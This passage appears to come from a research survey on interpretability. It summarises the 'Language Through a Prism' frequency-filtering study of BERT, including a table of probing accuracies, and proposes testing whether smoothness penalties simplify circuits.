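King and colleagues came close to testing whether smoothing makes a model's mechanisms easier to read. They trained GPT-2 with a penalty on trajectory curvature, but measured its predictions rather than its circuits or features. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) came closer in *Language Through a Prism*. They forced some of a model's units to change slowly and then checked what those units had learned.

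"Language Through a Prism" treats each unit's activity along a text as a signal and splits it into waves of different frequencies. Slow waves describe changes over paragraphs, and fast waves describe changes from word to word. The paper's "prism layer" divides the 768 units in BERT's last layer into five groups and keeps only one band of frequencies in each group. After training the model further with this layer, the researchers tested how well a simple classifier could extract different kinds of information from the hidden states.

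| Information | Ordinary BERT | BERT with prism layer | Slowest group only | Fastest group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the document | 32.2% | 51.0% | 45.1% | 5.3% |
| Purpose of an utterance, such as an apology | 47.1% | 54.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Part of speech | 95.9% | 94.4% | 16.8% | 84.1% |

The information became easier to locate, since a researcher looking for the topic would know to start with the slowest group, but the part-of-speech score fell by 1.5 percentage points. The model also became better at filling in a long gap from distant context. All three scores were lower with filtering at every layer than with a single prism layer at the end, probably because the extra filtering removed information that later layers needed.

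Some of the gain in topic accuracy does not require a smoother model. When Tamkin and colleagues applied the slowest filter to an ordinary BERT after training, it also raised topic accuracy well above that of the unfiltered hidden states. As with the temporal autoencoders, a better reading tool revealed information already in the model.

The prism layer applies a hard filter rather than a penalty. The tests measure what information a classifier can extract, but not how the model uses that information. Like AttentionDrop's blur, the prism layer would also need to be redesigned for models that generate text, because each filtered value depends on later words.

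Existing methods would be enough for a direct test. Researchers could take the procedure that Draye and colleagues used, keep the same ceiling on the loss, and replace the count of open gates with a smoothness penalty. They could then look for circuits on the same tasks and compare how many heads the circuits contain in the smoothed model, the sparse model, the original, and a copy trained for just as long without any penalty.
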